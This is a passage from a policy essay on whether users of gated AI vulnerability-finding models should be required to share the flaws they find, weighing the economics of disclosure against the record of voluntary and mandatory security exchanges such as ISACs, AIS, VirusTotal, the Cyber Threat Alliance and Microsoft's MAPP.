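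The bank has more reason to hide flaws when it finds many of them, because it can lose its access only once. Suppose the developer has an independent 5% chance of detecting each hidden flaw. Hiding one flaw saves the bank $150,000 but carries an expected loss of $200,000, so the bank reports it. Hiding twenty saves $3 million. The developer has a 64% chance of detecting at least one of them, which makes the expected loss about $2.6 million, so the bank hides them all. Hiding 27 saves $4.05 million, which is more than the $4 million the access is worth, so the bank would hide them even if it were certain to be caught.

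A real bank would not pay the full $150,000 every time, because its lawyers could approve a standard procedure once and the AI model could draft the reports. A model that finds so many flaws may also be worth more than $4 million to the bank. Still, losing access works best as a penalty when findings are rare, and developers grant access to these models because the models find so many flaws.

### Rival models lower the stakes

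*V* is the difference between what the bank can do with the model and what it could do with its next best alternative. When Glasswing began, the difference seemed large. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working exploits. Mythos Preview, the Glasswing model, scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

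Other tests found a smaller gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 7 May, a month after Glasswing's launch, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* says it is meant for those who secure critical infrastructure, so a large bank could reasonably hope to qualify. By late June an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

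A user that loses one of these models can therefore turn to the other. Firms already in both programmes, such as JPMorganChase, would not have to apply. If only one developer imposed a duty to share, a user that refused would risk losing only the difference in value between the two models. The table keeps the bank's net disclosure cost at $150,000 and changes only what the bank stands to lose.

| What the bank would lose | Value | Detection needed |
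|---|---|---|
| A year's access with no good substitute | $4 million | 3.75% |
| Six months' access, after which anyone can get a similar model | $2 million | 7.5% |
| A year's access when a rival model is nine-tenths as useful | $400,000 | 37.5% |
| A year's access when a rival model is almost as useful | $100,000 | No rate is high enough |

The six-month case is realistic. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. A developer cannot withdraw a model that the bank has downloaded to its own machines.

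Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Axios reported that US export controls barred Anthropic in June from letting foreign nationals use its models. A firm that expects to lose access whether or not it shares its findings has less reason to share them.

Naghizadeh and Liu's result is also weakened, because it depends on firms expecting their dealings to continue. If everyone knows the month in which access to a model will stop being special, nobody has a reason to share in that month. Nobody then has a reason to share in the month before, because nothing in the final month can reward it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Judging users on their past sharing each time a new model appears, as BSA's criteria might allow, would avoid this. A firm that stayed permanently six months behind would lose much more than $2 million, unless it could get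 each new model from someone else. Developers could strengthen the threat by adopting the same duty, since a developer that acted alone might lose its customers to a competitor that asked for less.

The spread of capable models also gives firms a selfish reason to share. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes searching almost free, attackers will find flaws whether or not anyone discloses them. The defender's only remaining head start is the period when it has the newest model and attackers are a generation behind. A bank that keeps the PDF flaw to itself must therefore expect someone to use it against the branch scanners soon. If that risk raised the bank's own benefit from disclosure from $50,000 to $150,000, the required detection rate in the first example would fall to 1.25%. None of the three security analyses includes an attacker racing to find the same flaw, so they probably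 understate this motive.

### Deciding not to look

In the example above, the bank has already found its flaw. A duty to disclose also affects whether a firm starts looking, because it changes what a discovery is worth.

Suppose a company that makes scanner software is considering running the AI model on an old part of its product. Finding and quietly fixing a flaw would be worth $300,000 to the company, and the search would cost $200,000, mostly in engineers' time. Without a duty to disclose, the company expects to gain $100,000 and goes ahead. If it must also disclose the flaw at a net cost of $150,000, it expects to lose $50,000 and does not look. The flaw stays in the product, and the company breaks no rule because it has found nothing to report.

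The company could instead plan to search and say nothing. It would lose access worth $4 million if caught, so this is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 2.5%, where the expected penalty is less than the $100,000 it would gain. Above 2.5%, it does not search. This company would not both search and share at any detection rate, so stricter enforcement could only stop it from searching.

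Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined the same problem for consumer products. In their analysis, a firm does not know how much harm its product will do but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers grow suspicious of silent firms, but they cannot tell which ones found bad news and which never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, firms must publish bad results too, so the research is worth less to them and fewer pay for it.

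Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Customers learn everything the firms know under a mandatory rule, but firms know more under a voluntary one, and they publish the good news. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

Their point about the incentive to look applies directly to AI models. The benefit they found in voluntary disclosure carries over less well, because a search for flaws produces little good news to publish. When a firm searches and stays silent, the public benefits only if the firm fixes what it finds. The scanner company's customers are safer once they install its update, even if they never learn why. But when the bank finds the flaw in the PDF library and repairs only its own copy, the library's other users get nothing. They would be no worse off if a duty to share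 had stopped the bank from searching. The risk of deterring searches is therefore a serious objection to a duty that covers a firm's own products, but a much weaker objection to one limited to other people's code.

Polinsky and Shavell also identify conditions that would remove the problem. If a government could dictate how much testing firms do, mandatory disclosure would not reduce it. An AI developer may be closer to that position than most regulators. It could require users to scan certain open-source libraries as a condition of access, and its usage records would give some indication of whether they had done so. Liability would also help, because a firm that had to compensate customers for any harm its product caused would want to warn them of dangers they could protect themselves against. If the scanner company had to pay for every break-in through its software, it would have a strong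 reason to tell hospitals that the update was urgent.

Other work suggests that reporting duties can make organisations look harder for some kinds of problem. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, found that firms that must share security information with authorities may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Breaches differ from unexploited flaws, however, because a firm usually wants to know about an intruder whether or not it has to report one, but can often tolerate not knowing about a flaw in its old code.

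AI also reduces the cost of searching. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* describes how language models make it cheaper to understand code, produce candidate flaws, demonstrate their effects, draft fixes and write reports that maintainers can use. If searching cost the scanner company $100,000 instead of $200,000, it would gain $50,000 even after disclosure, so it would search. The model could also cut part of the $150,000, though it cannot do much about an embarrassing announcement. A duty to disclose may therefore stop far fewer searches today than it would have in 2020.

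Searchers can also change what they search. Mosk studied independent researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws in other companies' software. After Glasswing firms began searching their own code with Mythos, researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. They were reacting to new competition, and a legal duty might have a different effect, but their behaviour suggests that people search where they expect to be rewarded. If a duty covered open-source libraries but exempted a firm's own products, firms might spend more of their time searching their own products.

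### Declining the offer

A firm can also avoid the duty to disclose by refusing access. Suppose again that the AI model is worth $4 million a year to each user and that every reportable finding costs $150,000 to disclose. A firm that expects ten findings a year would accept, since disclosing them would cost $1.5 million, but one that expects thirty would decline because its cost would be $4.5 million. The programme would then attract firms with few findings and lose those whose code most needs attention.

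This simple version exaggerates the problem, because a firm with thirty flaws probably values the model more than a firm with ten. If the firm gains more from each fix than it loses by searching for the flaw and disclosing it, extra flaws give it more reason to join. Firms will stay away if their losses from disclosure grow faster than the value of the fixes. A maker of old equipment might survive three security announcements but lose customers after the thirtieth. A consultancy whose main asset is its search methods could lose more by sharing one of them than it gains from a year with the model. The bank has less to fear if most of the flaws it finds are in other people's libraries.

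Weak enforcement makes this problem less visible, since a firm that expects to escape detection can accept the terms and keep quiet. Glasswing partners requested confidentiality protections at the outset, so some firms wanted something close to the opposite of a sharing duty. It is unclear whether those firms would have refused access with a duty attached, because Anthropic did not offer them that choice.

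Raising the penalty for withholding findings, or the chance of detection, makes users more likely to share what they find, but it also makes some searches less attractive and access less appealing to firms with much to hide. Reducing what users lose by disclosing encourages them to share, to search and to seek access. Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014), in *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments*, propose one way to do this for competing firms that use a common platform and decide first how much to search for flaws, then how much to share. A mediator collects the flaws each firm has found and controls what passes between them, so that no firm fears losing its competitive advantage. In their model, this can encourage searching and sharing without payments.

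The ten banks that use the same PDF library are in a similar position. An AI developer or an ISAC could act as their mediator and send the flaw to the maintainer without revealing which bank found it. The banks would have to trust the mediator with a collection of unpatched flaws, which would be an attractive target for attackers.

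## What happened when security sharing was voluntary?

The US government has encouraged American companies to share security information since 1998. Thousands of organisations have joined exchanges for this purpose, but in the government programme with the best public figures, a single participant has twice supplied most of the material. This voluntary record is the baseline for judging whether a duty to share would do better.

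### Information sharing and analysis centers

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which aimed to protect power grids, banks, telephone networks and similar infrastructure from attack. Private companies owned most of this infrastructure, so the government could not secure it alone. The directive encouraged them to create a centre that would collect reports of threats and flaws, analyse them, remove identifying details and pass them on. The companies could decide how the centre would work, and none had to join. Instead of sharing one centre, each sector built its own. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and electricity, health care, aviation and others followed.

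Suppose the bank from the earlier examples notices criminals emailing it malicious PDFs. Its staff can enter the sender's address and the file's fingerprint on FS-ISAC's members' site, with or without the bank's name. Analysts at the centre check the submission, remove details that would identify the bank, and alert the other members, some of whom feed such alerts straight into their security software. The bank also chooses a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common marking system, to show how widely recipients may share the information. The hospital is not a member of FS-ISAC, but the health sector's centre can warn it if the marking allows.

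Anonymity reduces the damage to reputation that makes firms reluctant to share. Sharing still takes engineers' time, though, and anonymity makes free-riding harder to detect because members can't tell which others contribute.

Members usually pay an annual fee that rises with their size. In the 2010s FS-ISAC charged from a few hundred dollars for a small institution to about $50,000 for the largest. The fee pays for analysts and software, but a member can remain in good standing without ever submitting a report. Members therefore share the centre's running costs but can still free-ride on each other's information. Some centres have relied on public money instead. The centre for state and local governments was largely free to members until federal funding ended in September 2025, when it switched to paid membership.

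Specialists usually rank FS-ISAC above most other centres, partly because the same criminals often attack one bank after another with the same tools, which makes one bank's warning immediately useful to the next. Banks can also count the money they lose to successful attacks, and the largest banks employ teams to study attackers. This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that larger firms share more.

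In November 2014 the US banking regulators also jointly recommended that financial institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC, and a bank that didn't could expect its examiners to ask why. So even the best-regarded voluntary exchange grew with some official pressure, though banks were pressed only to join, not to share information.

The centres publish membership totals much more readily than figures on who contributes, so it is hard to tell which members share information and which only receive it. Only receiving is not always a failing, since a community bank with two IT staff may have nothing to report that a large bank has not already seen.

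### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's exchange is better documented. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service now run by its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A participant's computer sends a threat indicator in a standard format. Software checks it for personal information and refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The service then removes the sender's identity and sends the indicator to the other participants' computers in real time. Federal agencies have one feed, and anyone else who signs the terms of use can receive another. Contributing is voluntary, so a company can receive the feed without sending anything.

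The DHS Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, has reviewed the service every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column includes "defensive measures", which are ways to block or detect a threat.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and measures shared |
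|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing, not because companies withdrew en masse. The agency had been supplying about nine million indicators. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Inspector General found that it stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS.

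The recovery in 2024 also came from one source. A private security platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the public feed and 83% of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the yearly total probably counts the same ones twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, up from 1.1 million in 2023.

The platform collects indicators from its own customers and forwards them, so the contributions listed under one company's name may have come from many organisations. These organisations seem to have contributed through a product they already used, which suggests that sharing grows when it takes little extra effort. That works for addresses and file fingerprints, which software can collect by itself, but it would work less well for the bank's PDF flaw, which an engineer has to confirm and explain.

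The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and the Inspector General blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024), the Inspector General also reviewed 2019 and 2020, when both participation and volume were rising, and found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats.

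CISA officials gave the Inspector General more reasons. Participants had trouble picking out the indicators that mattered to their sector, and many security products did not reliably support the format AIS uses. Some federal agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing their information for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing new to offer. CISA has tried to make sorting easier by scoring each indicator, so that participants can filter out those with low scores.

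The number of non-federal participants fell by 165 in four years. Free-riding alone does not explain this well, because the exchange was free and a free-rider would have had good reason to stay and keep taking the feed. Many of the organisations that left had presumably decided that the feed was not worth the trouble of staying connected. Free-riding may still have contributed indirectly. If the firms with the best information kept it to themselves, the feed would have been less useful, and others would have had less reason to stay.

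Those who remained may value the service. Private participants interviewed by the Inspector General called it useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked for comment responded, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per organisation protected is lower, because some participants are ISACs that can pass warnings to their members.

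### Legal protection, and what happened when it lapsed

Companies often cite legal risk as a reason not to share. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which reduces that risk without requiring companies to share. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the threat indicators they share, and from antitrust claims for sharing them with competitors. The public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain what companies give the government. Sharing also does not forfeit legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

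The Act also confirms that nobody has a duty to share information or to act on what they receive, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains. In the earlier inequality, *c* − *b* ≤ *p* × *V*, the Act lowers *c*, which is what a company loses by disclosing. But a company that stays silent has no access to lose, so the right-hand side is zero. The company will therefore share only if *b*, its benefit from disclosing, is at least as large as *c*.

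The Act's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so the bank's report of the PDF flaw would probably qualify for protection. The instructions and test set-up that led the model to the flaw fit the definition less clearly. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argued that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but that Congress should update them. One of his examples was distillation attacks, which copy a model by training another on its answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November that experts consider uncertainty about liability a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

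Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has struggled to renew it. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026.

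In early December the Act was days from expiring. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible. He will accept a long renewal only if it comes with a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November and will replace him as chairman in January, after the Act is due to expire.

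The lapses were a rough test of how much the legal protections matter. If fear of lawsuits were the main thing holding companies back, sharing should have dropped sharply in October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that officials and industry executives worried the government was receiving less information. But a year later Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

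Daniel's members are a poor sample for this test because the alliance requires them to contribute and they were already used to doing so. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing for other reasons. Still, his account suggests that legal protection matters most when a company is deciding whether to start sharing. Many users of a gated AI model would be in that position, particularly hospitals and utilities that have never reported a flaw in anyone else's software. If an AI developer required them to share while the Act kept lapsing and being revived, they would have to accept a legal risk that changed every few months.

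### The price of keeping lists private

*The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) measured, in one industry, the harm done when an organisation keeps useful information to itself, which the exchanges described so far do not measure. Phishing websites imitate a bank's site to steal customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist "take-down" companies to find these sites and get them removed, usually by contacting whoever hosts the site or registered its address.

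*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that take-down companies believed they removed phishing sites within a few hours, but Moore and Clayton had measured an average lifetime of a few days. To find out why, they collected six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including the private lists of two take-down companies. For each fake bank site, they could then check whether and when the bank's take-down company had learned of it.

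The two companies each had about 50 to 100 banks as clients. More than a third of the pages impersonating those banks were unknown to the company the bank had hired, Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. Sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company did not know about them. When it learned of a site later than somebody else did, the site lasted about two days longer on average, according to CircleID (2008).

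Using what they called a "rough and ready" model, Moore and Clayton estimated that the extra days phishing sites stayed up because companies failed to share put another $326 million a year at risk. Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) quoted the figure from their own account. The estimate uses only two companies' lists, so the total for the industry could have been higher. Some of the money at risk may not have been lost, since banks can block or reverse some fraudulent payments.

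The five days may also overstate what sharing would have achieved. The sites a company misses may be harder to remove than those it finds, for example because their hosts ignore complaints, and would then have lasted longer even if everyone had known about them. The two-day figure has a similar weakness. Still, a company can't remove a site it doesn't know about, and it could have learned of many such sites from its competitor's list at almost no cost.

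The companies kept their lists private because they competed partly on how many sites they could find. Giving the list to a rival would have protected the rival's clients and made the rival more attractive to new ones. Moore tried to persuade the companies to share, as antivirus companies do, but failed. A consultancy has much the same reason to keep its search methods private.

The banks paid the take-down companies and would have gained from a combined list, so they could have insisted on sharing in their contracts. However, each bank would have had to use its own bargaining power for a benefit that went mostly to other banks, which is the free-rider problem again. A sharing obligation on model access is the same kind of bargain, except that the supplier imposes the condition instead of the customer. An AI developer can put that condition into every user's contract, so it doesn't face the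 free-rider problem in the same form.

Moore and Clayton could measure withheld information only because both companies let them see their private lists. The Inspector General had no equivalent for AIS. A participant that sends nothing may be withholding a hundred indicators or may have none, and the public figures are the same in either case. The American record can therefore show that a few participants make most of the contributions, but it can't show how much of the non-sharing is free-riding, because it doesn't include what non-contributors had found.

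### Sharing among AI developers

AI developers and governments have begun to set up security exchanges for AI itself. In July 2025, the White House included an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan. Companies would use it to share information about threats to AI security, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security. Singh still described it as a plan after Project Glasswing had begun. She saw it as an alternative to private groups such as Glasswing, which she thought could run into antitrust trouble.

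In July 2026 the White House announced a coordination group through which leading AI developers and providers of essential services would share flaws found by advanced models and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). These flaws come closer to the findings a sharing obligation would cover. The White House's cyber director did not specify which developers were taking part.

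In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes the chip maker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has the exchange with the longest record. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. By May 2026 the members taking part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they share: weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons.

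The agreement mainly covers flaws in AI models, not flaws that models find in other software. If Anthropic learned of a trick that made its model write ransomware, it could warn OpenAI to check for the same weakness. The agreement would not cover the PDF flaw, even if an engineer at a member company found it.

Recipients may use what they receive only for purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. This restriction addresses the fear that a rival will use shared information to win business, which helped keep the take-down companies from sharing. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Its members are six large companies that expect to deal with each other for years, which is close to the conditions under which Naghizadeh and Liu found that sharing could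 last.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had used the agreement to share all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. Three months later, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called the first year's results promising and repeated a plan to bring in other AI developers.

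The Forum made these statements about its own members, and neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of companies that contributed, or how long they waited before telling the others. One company could have supplied nearly everything, as happened with AIS. With only six members, the companies may have a fair idea of who contributes, but they can't tell how many jailbreaks a competitor has found and kept to itself.

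## Do exchanges that require contributions get useful ones?

Some security exchanges withhold benefits from firms that do not contribute, and this has led competitors to share material they had good reason to keep to themselves. How useful that material is depends largely on how the exchange measures contributions. Volume is the easiest to measure, but a security company can share a lot of material without giving up anything it values.

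### VirusTotal's rule of May 2016

VirusTotal is a Google-owned website where anyone can submit a suspicious file. Dozens of antivirus scanners check the file, and the sender gets a report listing each scanner's result. The companies that make the scanners get the file, which helps them recognise new malware. Security firms can also use an automated service that delivers files and results in bulk.

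A verdict takes more work to produce than a file because it depends on the scanner company's own research. By 2016, several young security firms were using the verdicts without contributing a scanner. Executives on both sides of the resulting dispute told Reuters that some firms relied on the database completely and kept their own analysis private for fear that others would discover this, according to Arab News' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016). The older companies also supplied most of the 400,000 or so files that arrived each day, since their products ran on the most machines. They pressed VirusTotal to change its terms. Genes argued the case for Trend Micro, one of the older firms, in *All in for security*, pointing out that traditional antivirus companies had generally provided their scanners from the start.

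Under a new rule in VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016), a scanning company had to add its scanner to the public site before it could receive other companies' verdicts through the automated service. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the standards of AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing, so a firm could not qualify with a token product.

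Reuters' sources expected the rule to affect Cylance, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Cylance had stopped using the verdicts two weeks earlier because it did not want to share its technology. SentinelOne acknowledged that VirusTotal had cut it off against its will, and bought or built a replacement feed. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers the change would not affect them, because it did not rely on outside verdicts and would still receive every file.

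VirusTotal had withheld the verdicts but not the files, which softened the penalty. This probably protected some of the firms' customers, who had done nothing wrong and would have been easier to attack if their security firm had lost both. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing company AV-TEST, still expected detection rates to fall at firms that lost the verdicts. Cylance's executives said their detection rate had not fallen. Firms that had depended on the verdicts had a reason to deny that dependence, so their statements are weak evidence that the penalty was mild.

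CrowdStrike joined VirusTotal that August. Menn (2016), in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*, reported that it had contributed a machine-learning part of its detection system, and that two more young companies would probably join within weeks. SentinelOne and Cylance were still staying out. SentinelOne said this was because its product judged programs by their behavior, and VirusTotal could not accept that kind of analysis. Scanners from SentinelOne, Cylance and Palo Alto Networks later appeared on VirusTotal.

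The rule therefore brought in contributions, and it had some unusual advantages. Anyone can see whether a company's scanner is on the site, so a firm cannot pretend to contribute. Once a scanner is there, each further verdict requires almost nothing more from its owner. Users can also judge quality to some extent, because every verdict appears next to competitors' verdicts.

Companies could still contribute less than they appeared to. CrowdStrike added only part of its system. A company could also make its scanner look better by copying other companies' verdicts, which made more scanners appear to have flagged a file without adding any evidence against it. VirusTotal's terms forbade companies to copy verdicts without doing their own checks. Companies had long complained about copying, and Reuters had reported that at least one victim retaliated with sabotage.

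### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance, which Michael Daniel heads, requires its members to share threat indicators. Four competing security companies, Palo Alto Networks, Symantec, Fortinet and McAfee (then part of Intel), started it informally in 2014 and turned it into a non-profit organisation in 2017. Rick Howard, then Palo Alto Networks' chief security officer, said in SearchSecurity's *Q&A* that the founders required sharing because they had looked at the ISACs and concluded that only the large members shared, while hundreds of small ones just used what they received.

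At first each member had to share 1,000 unique pieces of malicious code a day. Howard received a daily report on whether any company had missed the target. If one had, the others telephoned to complain, and it made up the shortfall the next day. The members complied, but the target was very low. Palo Alto Networks alone was collecting 20 million samples a week, so it could meet the target by sharing about one in every 2,900. Howard himself judged that this was "not moving the needle".

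In a more ambitious project in 2015, analysts from the four founding companies worked together for 90 days on CryptoWall 3, a type of ransomware. Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* reported that each company knew something about it that the others did not. Together they identified 839 web addresses that the criminals used to control infected machines, and about 407,000 attempted infections. The project also showed that the number of indicators a company shares is a poor measure of their value. One company might send 100 indicators too common to point to any particular attacker, while another sent a single indicator that tied the whole campaign together.

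By 2017 the Alliance had replaced the count with a score, which Daniel explained in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017). An indicator new to the Alliance earned five points, and each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted, earned ten. Members needed at least 10,000 points a day. The table applies those values to some possible submissions.

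| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 new addresses with no context | 10,000 |
| 400 new addresses with two pieces of context each | 10,000 |
| 100 new but unimportant addresses with no context | 500 |
| One new address that identifies a whole campaign, with three pieces of context | 35 |

The score gave members a strong reason to add context, because members that did so needed to send only a fifth as many indicators. It also gave them less reason to resend old material. But it still rated 100 unimportant addresses far above the one that mattered, because an indicator's importance often becomes clear only after someone has used it. Daniel expected to refine the formula as the Alliance learned what its members valued. In *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, Jenkins, the Alliance's chief analytic officer, describes a later version that also rewards speed.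 Jenkins adds that each contribution carries the sender's name, so members have to stand by what they send.

Knowing what other members have not seen can be useful, but it earns no points because it is not an indicator. When the WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017, security companies searched for the phishing emails they assumed were carrying it. The Alliance's members compared notes and found that none of them had seen one, which suggested that the malware was spreading another way. Daniel told SC Media that this probably cut the response time by 24 to 72 hours.

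Jenkins put the Alliance's volume of sharing at more than 3.5 million indicators a month, or about 42 million a year, against 12 million in the best year of AIS, the US government's voluntary exchange. The two organisations may count differently, however. The Alliance's members also sell products that gather indicators automatically from customers' machines, so they would have had far more to share than a typical AIS participant even without a rule.

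There is some evidence that the material was useful too. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) reported that many members found 40 to 50% of the shared data new to them. In one case, a shared sample let a member prepare defences that stopped attacks on 29 organisations. Palo Alto Networks, a founding member that wanted others to join, selected these successes. Even so, a feed is worth having if nearly half of it is new, especially when a computer can discard the rest.

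A company that stops contributing can lose its membership, but Daniel told SC Media that the Alliance, which then had 26 members, had never expelled anyone for freeloading. Perhaps the threat of expulsion was enough, or perhaps the minimum was so easy to meet that nobody fell short for long. The early target of 1,000 samples supports the second explanation, and Jenkins acknowledges that members "don't share everything with each other". Daniel (2025) argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that partial sharing is still useful. The minimum keeps out firms that would give nothing, but it doesn't measure how much members hold back.

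Members also show each other unpublished research, usually 24 to 72 hours early, so that everyone can prepare defences before attackers read it. The required minimum seems to have little to do with this. Members had shared more than 215 reports this way when Jenkins wrote, and he attributes the sharing to the trust they built by meeting regularly. Howard said the founders came to trust each other by meeting many times and drinking beer together. A required minimum may have helped by assuring members that nobody was taking advantage of them, but an AI developer could not expect the same result from thousands of users who never meet.

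### The Microsoft Active Protections Program

In the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), the organiser supplies the valuable information. Microsoft usually releases security patches once a month. Shortly before each release, it gives security companies details of the flaws so that their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the patches. In return, Microsoft expects these companies to build the protections and send back data on what their products detect (telemetry).

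The entry rules favour firms that will use the details for defence and keep them secret. According to Microsoft, a partner must sign a nondisclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and create its own protections instead of relying on another company's. It must also declare any obligation to report flaws to third parties and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe. Makers of tools for attacking systems cannot join, even if their customers use the tools only for authorised tests.

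Partners must then send Microsoft two reports for each monthly release. They send feedback on Microsoft's information ten days after the release. Thirty days after the release, they list the flaws for which they built protections and supply telemetry on how those protections performed. Partners that fall short face suspension and possibly expulsion. This is close to a complete rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, because it specifies an act, a recipient, a deadline and a penalty. It also requires partners to report results, so they cannot satisfy the 30-day report with old malware samples, although they could exaggerate how well their protections work.

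Partners that contribute more can get the details earlier. New partners usually get them 24 hours before the patches. Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections effectively can get them five days before, and Microsoft invites a few highly trusted partners to help test its guidance. A firm that does only the minimum therefore gives up the chance of earlier access, even if Microsoft never suspends it.

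The details are as useful to attackers as to defenders, and MAPP has had at least one leak. In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, code for attacking it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised a piece of data from his own report in the code. Microsoft investigated, concluded that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its nondisclosure agreement, and removed the company from the programme. Microsoft also tightened its controls, starting with that May's release.

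Two later cases are less clear. In early 2021, attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers surged just before a patch came out, and some of the attackers' tools resembled code that Microsoft had given partners a week earlier. Microsoft investigated a possible leak. But some attackers had been using the flaws since January, so a leak could explain the surge but not the original attacks. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the patch and after partners had received the details. Microsoft again investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. However, a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, so others knew such a flaw existed and might have found it independently.

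Microsoft responded in 2025 by limiting what some Chinese firms received. Under its current rules, partners cannot rise above the lowest tier if their country has a mandatory disclosure law, such as China's requirement that companies report flaws to the government. They get general information six hours before the patches and no working demonstration code, even if they have never leaked anything and have filed every report on time. Microsoft evidently decided that a partner's good behaviour was not enough if someone else could compel it to pass the details on.

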